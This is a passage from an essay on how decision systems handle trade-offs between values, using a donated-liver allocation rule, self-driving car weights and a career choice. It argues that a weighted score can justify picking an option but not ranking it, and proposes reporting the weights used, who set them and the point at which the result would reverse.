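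The benefit of letting a system revise its aims is the most speculative. Wang grants that the revision could stay within limits, but points out that adjusting priorities may be very hard to distinguish from replacing them. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves even if a machine becomes able to. Wang reaches no verdict, but there seems to be little reason to take the risk as long as asking or picking is acceptable.

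### The case for a single score

A fourth response, used by most existing systems, is to apply fixed weights and choose the option with the highest total. There are serious arguments for it, although Wang mentions it only as a trivial way to get a selection without resolving anything.

Acting always involves some trade-off. Any path a self-driving car takes gives a certain amount of safety and a certain amount of comfort. A designer who refuses to set weights leaves the trade-off to a model's learned tendencies or an official's mood.

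Written weights also let other people examine the trade-off. The candidate rule for donated livers starts with a patient's medical urgency and subtracts a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. If one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles away, and another has an urgency of 34 and is 500 miles away, a penalty of 1.2 points per 100 miles gives the nearer patient 28.8 and the sicker one 28, so the nearer patient gets the liver. The sicker patient's family can see the 1.2, ask who chose it, and argue that it should be lower. They could not do this if a surgeon had weighed urgency against distance in private. Policymakers can also simulate different penalties before adopting one, as Bertsimas and colleagues did.

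A single score has further practical advantages. A system that uses one can't end up with something worse through a chain of swaps, because every swap has to keep the total the same or raise it. It takes the sugar in Hare's puzzle. It also treats people in the same position alike, which a coin flip doesn't.

None of this requires the score to measure value. Wang describes the weights in a car's planning software as "pragmatic, not normative". A committee could likewise treat 1.2 points per 100 miles as a rule for deciding, much as a football league uses goal difference to separate teams with the same number of points without claiming that it shows which team is better.

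### Picking is not ranking

These arguments justify using a single score to pick an option, but not presenting the resulting order as a ranking of how good the options are.

A choice implies a trade-off, but a much less exact one than a weight suggests. Offering the liver to the nearer patient is consistent with any penalty above 1 point per 100 miles, so the decision alone does not commit anyone to a penalty of 1.2. Likewise, someone who chooses the higher-paid legal career over the musical one has acted as if the weight on financial security were above about 0.488. That person need not think that any particular weight is correct, or that law is better. Choosing one option to act on does not require a claim about how every pair of options compares.

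If two patients' claims are on a par and a hospital tells the sicker patient's family that the other patient had a better claim, it has told them something false. It could truthfully tell them that both patients had strong claims and that a published rule decided between them. If a developer later trains a new model on the outcomes, the model will learn that the nearer patient was the right choice, although the committee only needed a way to decide. When the scores are only a rule for deciding, a slightly higher total is a reason to choose an option under that rule, not evidence that the option is better.

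A system should therefore check whether the order changes within the range of weights that the people responsible regard as acceptable. If it doesn't, the system can simply report that one option is better, and nobody needs to read about the weights. The doctor's lie about the tumour is a case like this. If the order does change, the output should contain at least the following:

- the option that the rule picked, described as a pick
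- the weight that the rule used, and who set it
- the weight at which the order would reverse
- the range of weights that those responsible accept, and why they accept it
- any missing fact that could settle the choice

For the liver, this could take three sentences: "The rule offers the liver to the nearer patient, using the committee's penalty of 1.2 points per 100 miles. With a penalty below 1 point, it would offer the liver to the sicker patient. The committee considers any penalty from 0.8 to 1.2 defensible, so this result does not show that the nearer patient has the stronger claim."

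The scores of 28.8 and 28 would add nothing useful to this notice, and a reader might mistake the 0.8 gap for a small but real difference in merit. The reversal point is more informative because it shows the family what they would have to dispute.

In a hard choice about someone's own life, the system could leave the final pick to the person, as Chang recommends. A careers adviser could explain that law comes first for people who give financial security slightly more weight and music for those who give it slightly less, then ask the user which they want to stand for. A self-driving car has no time to ask, but its makers can publish its weights in advance, along with the kinds of situation in which a small change in them would alter the car's path. They can also record those situations when they occur on the road.
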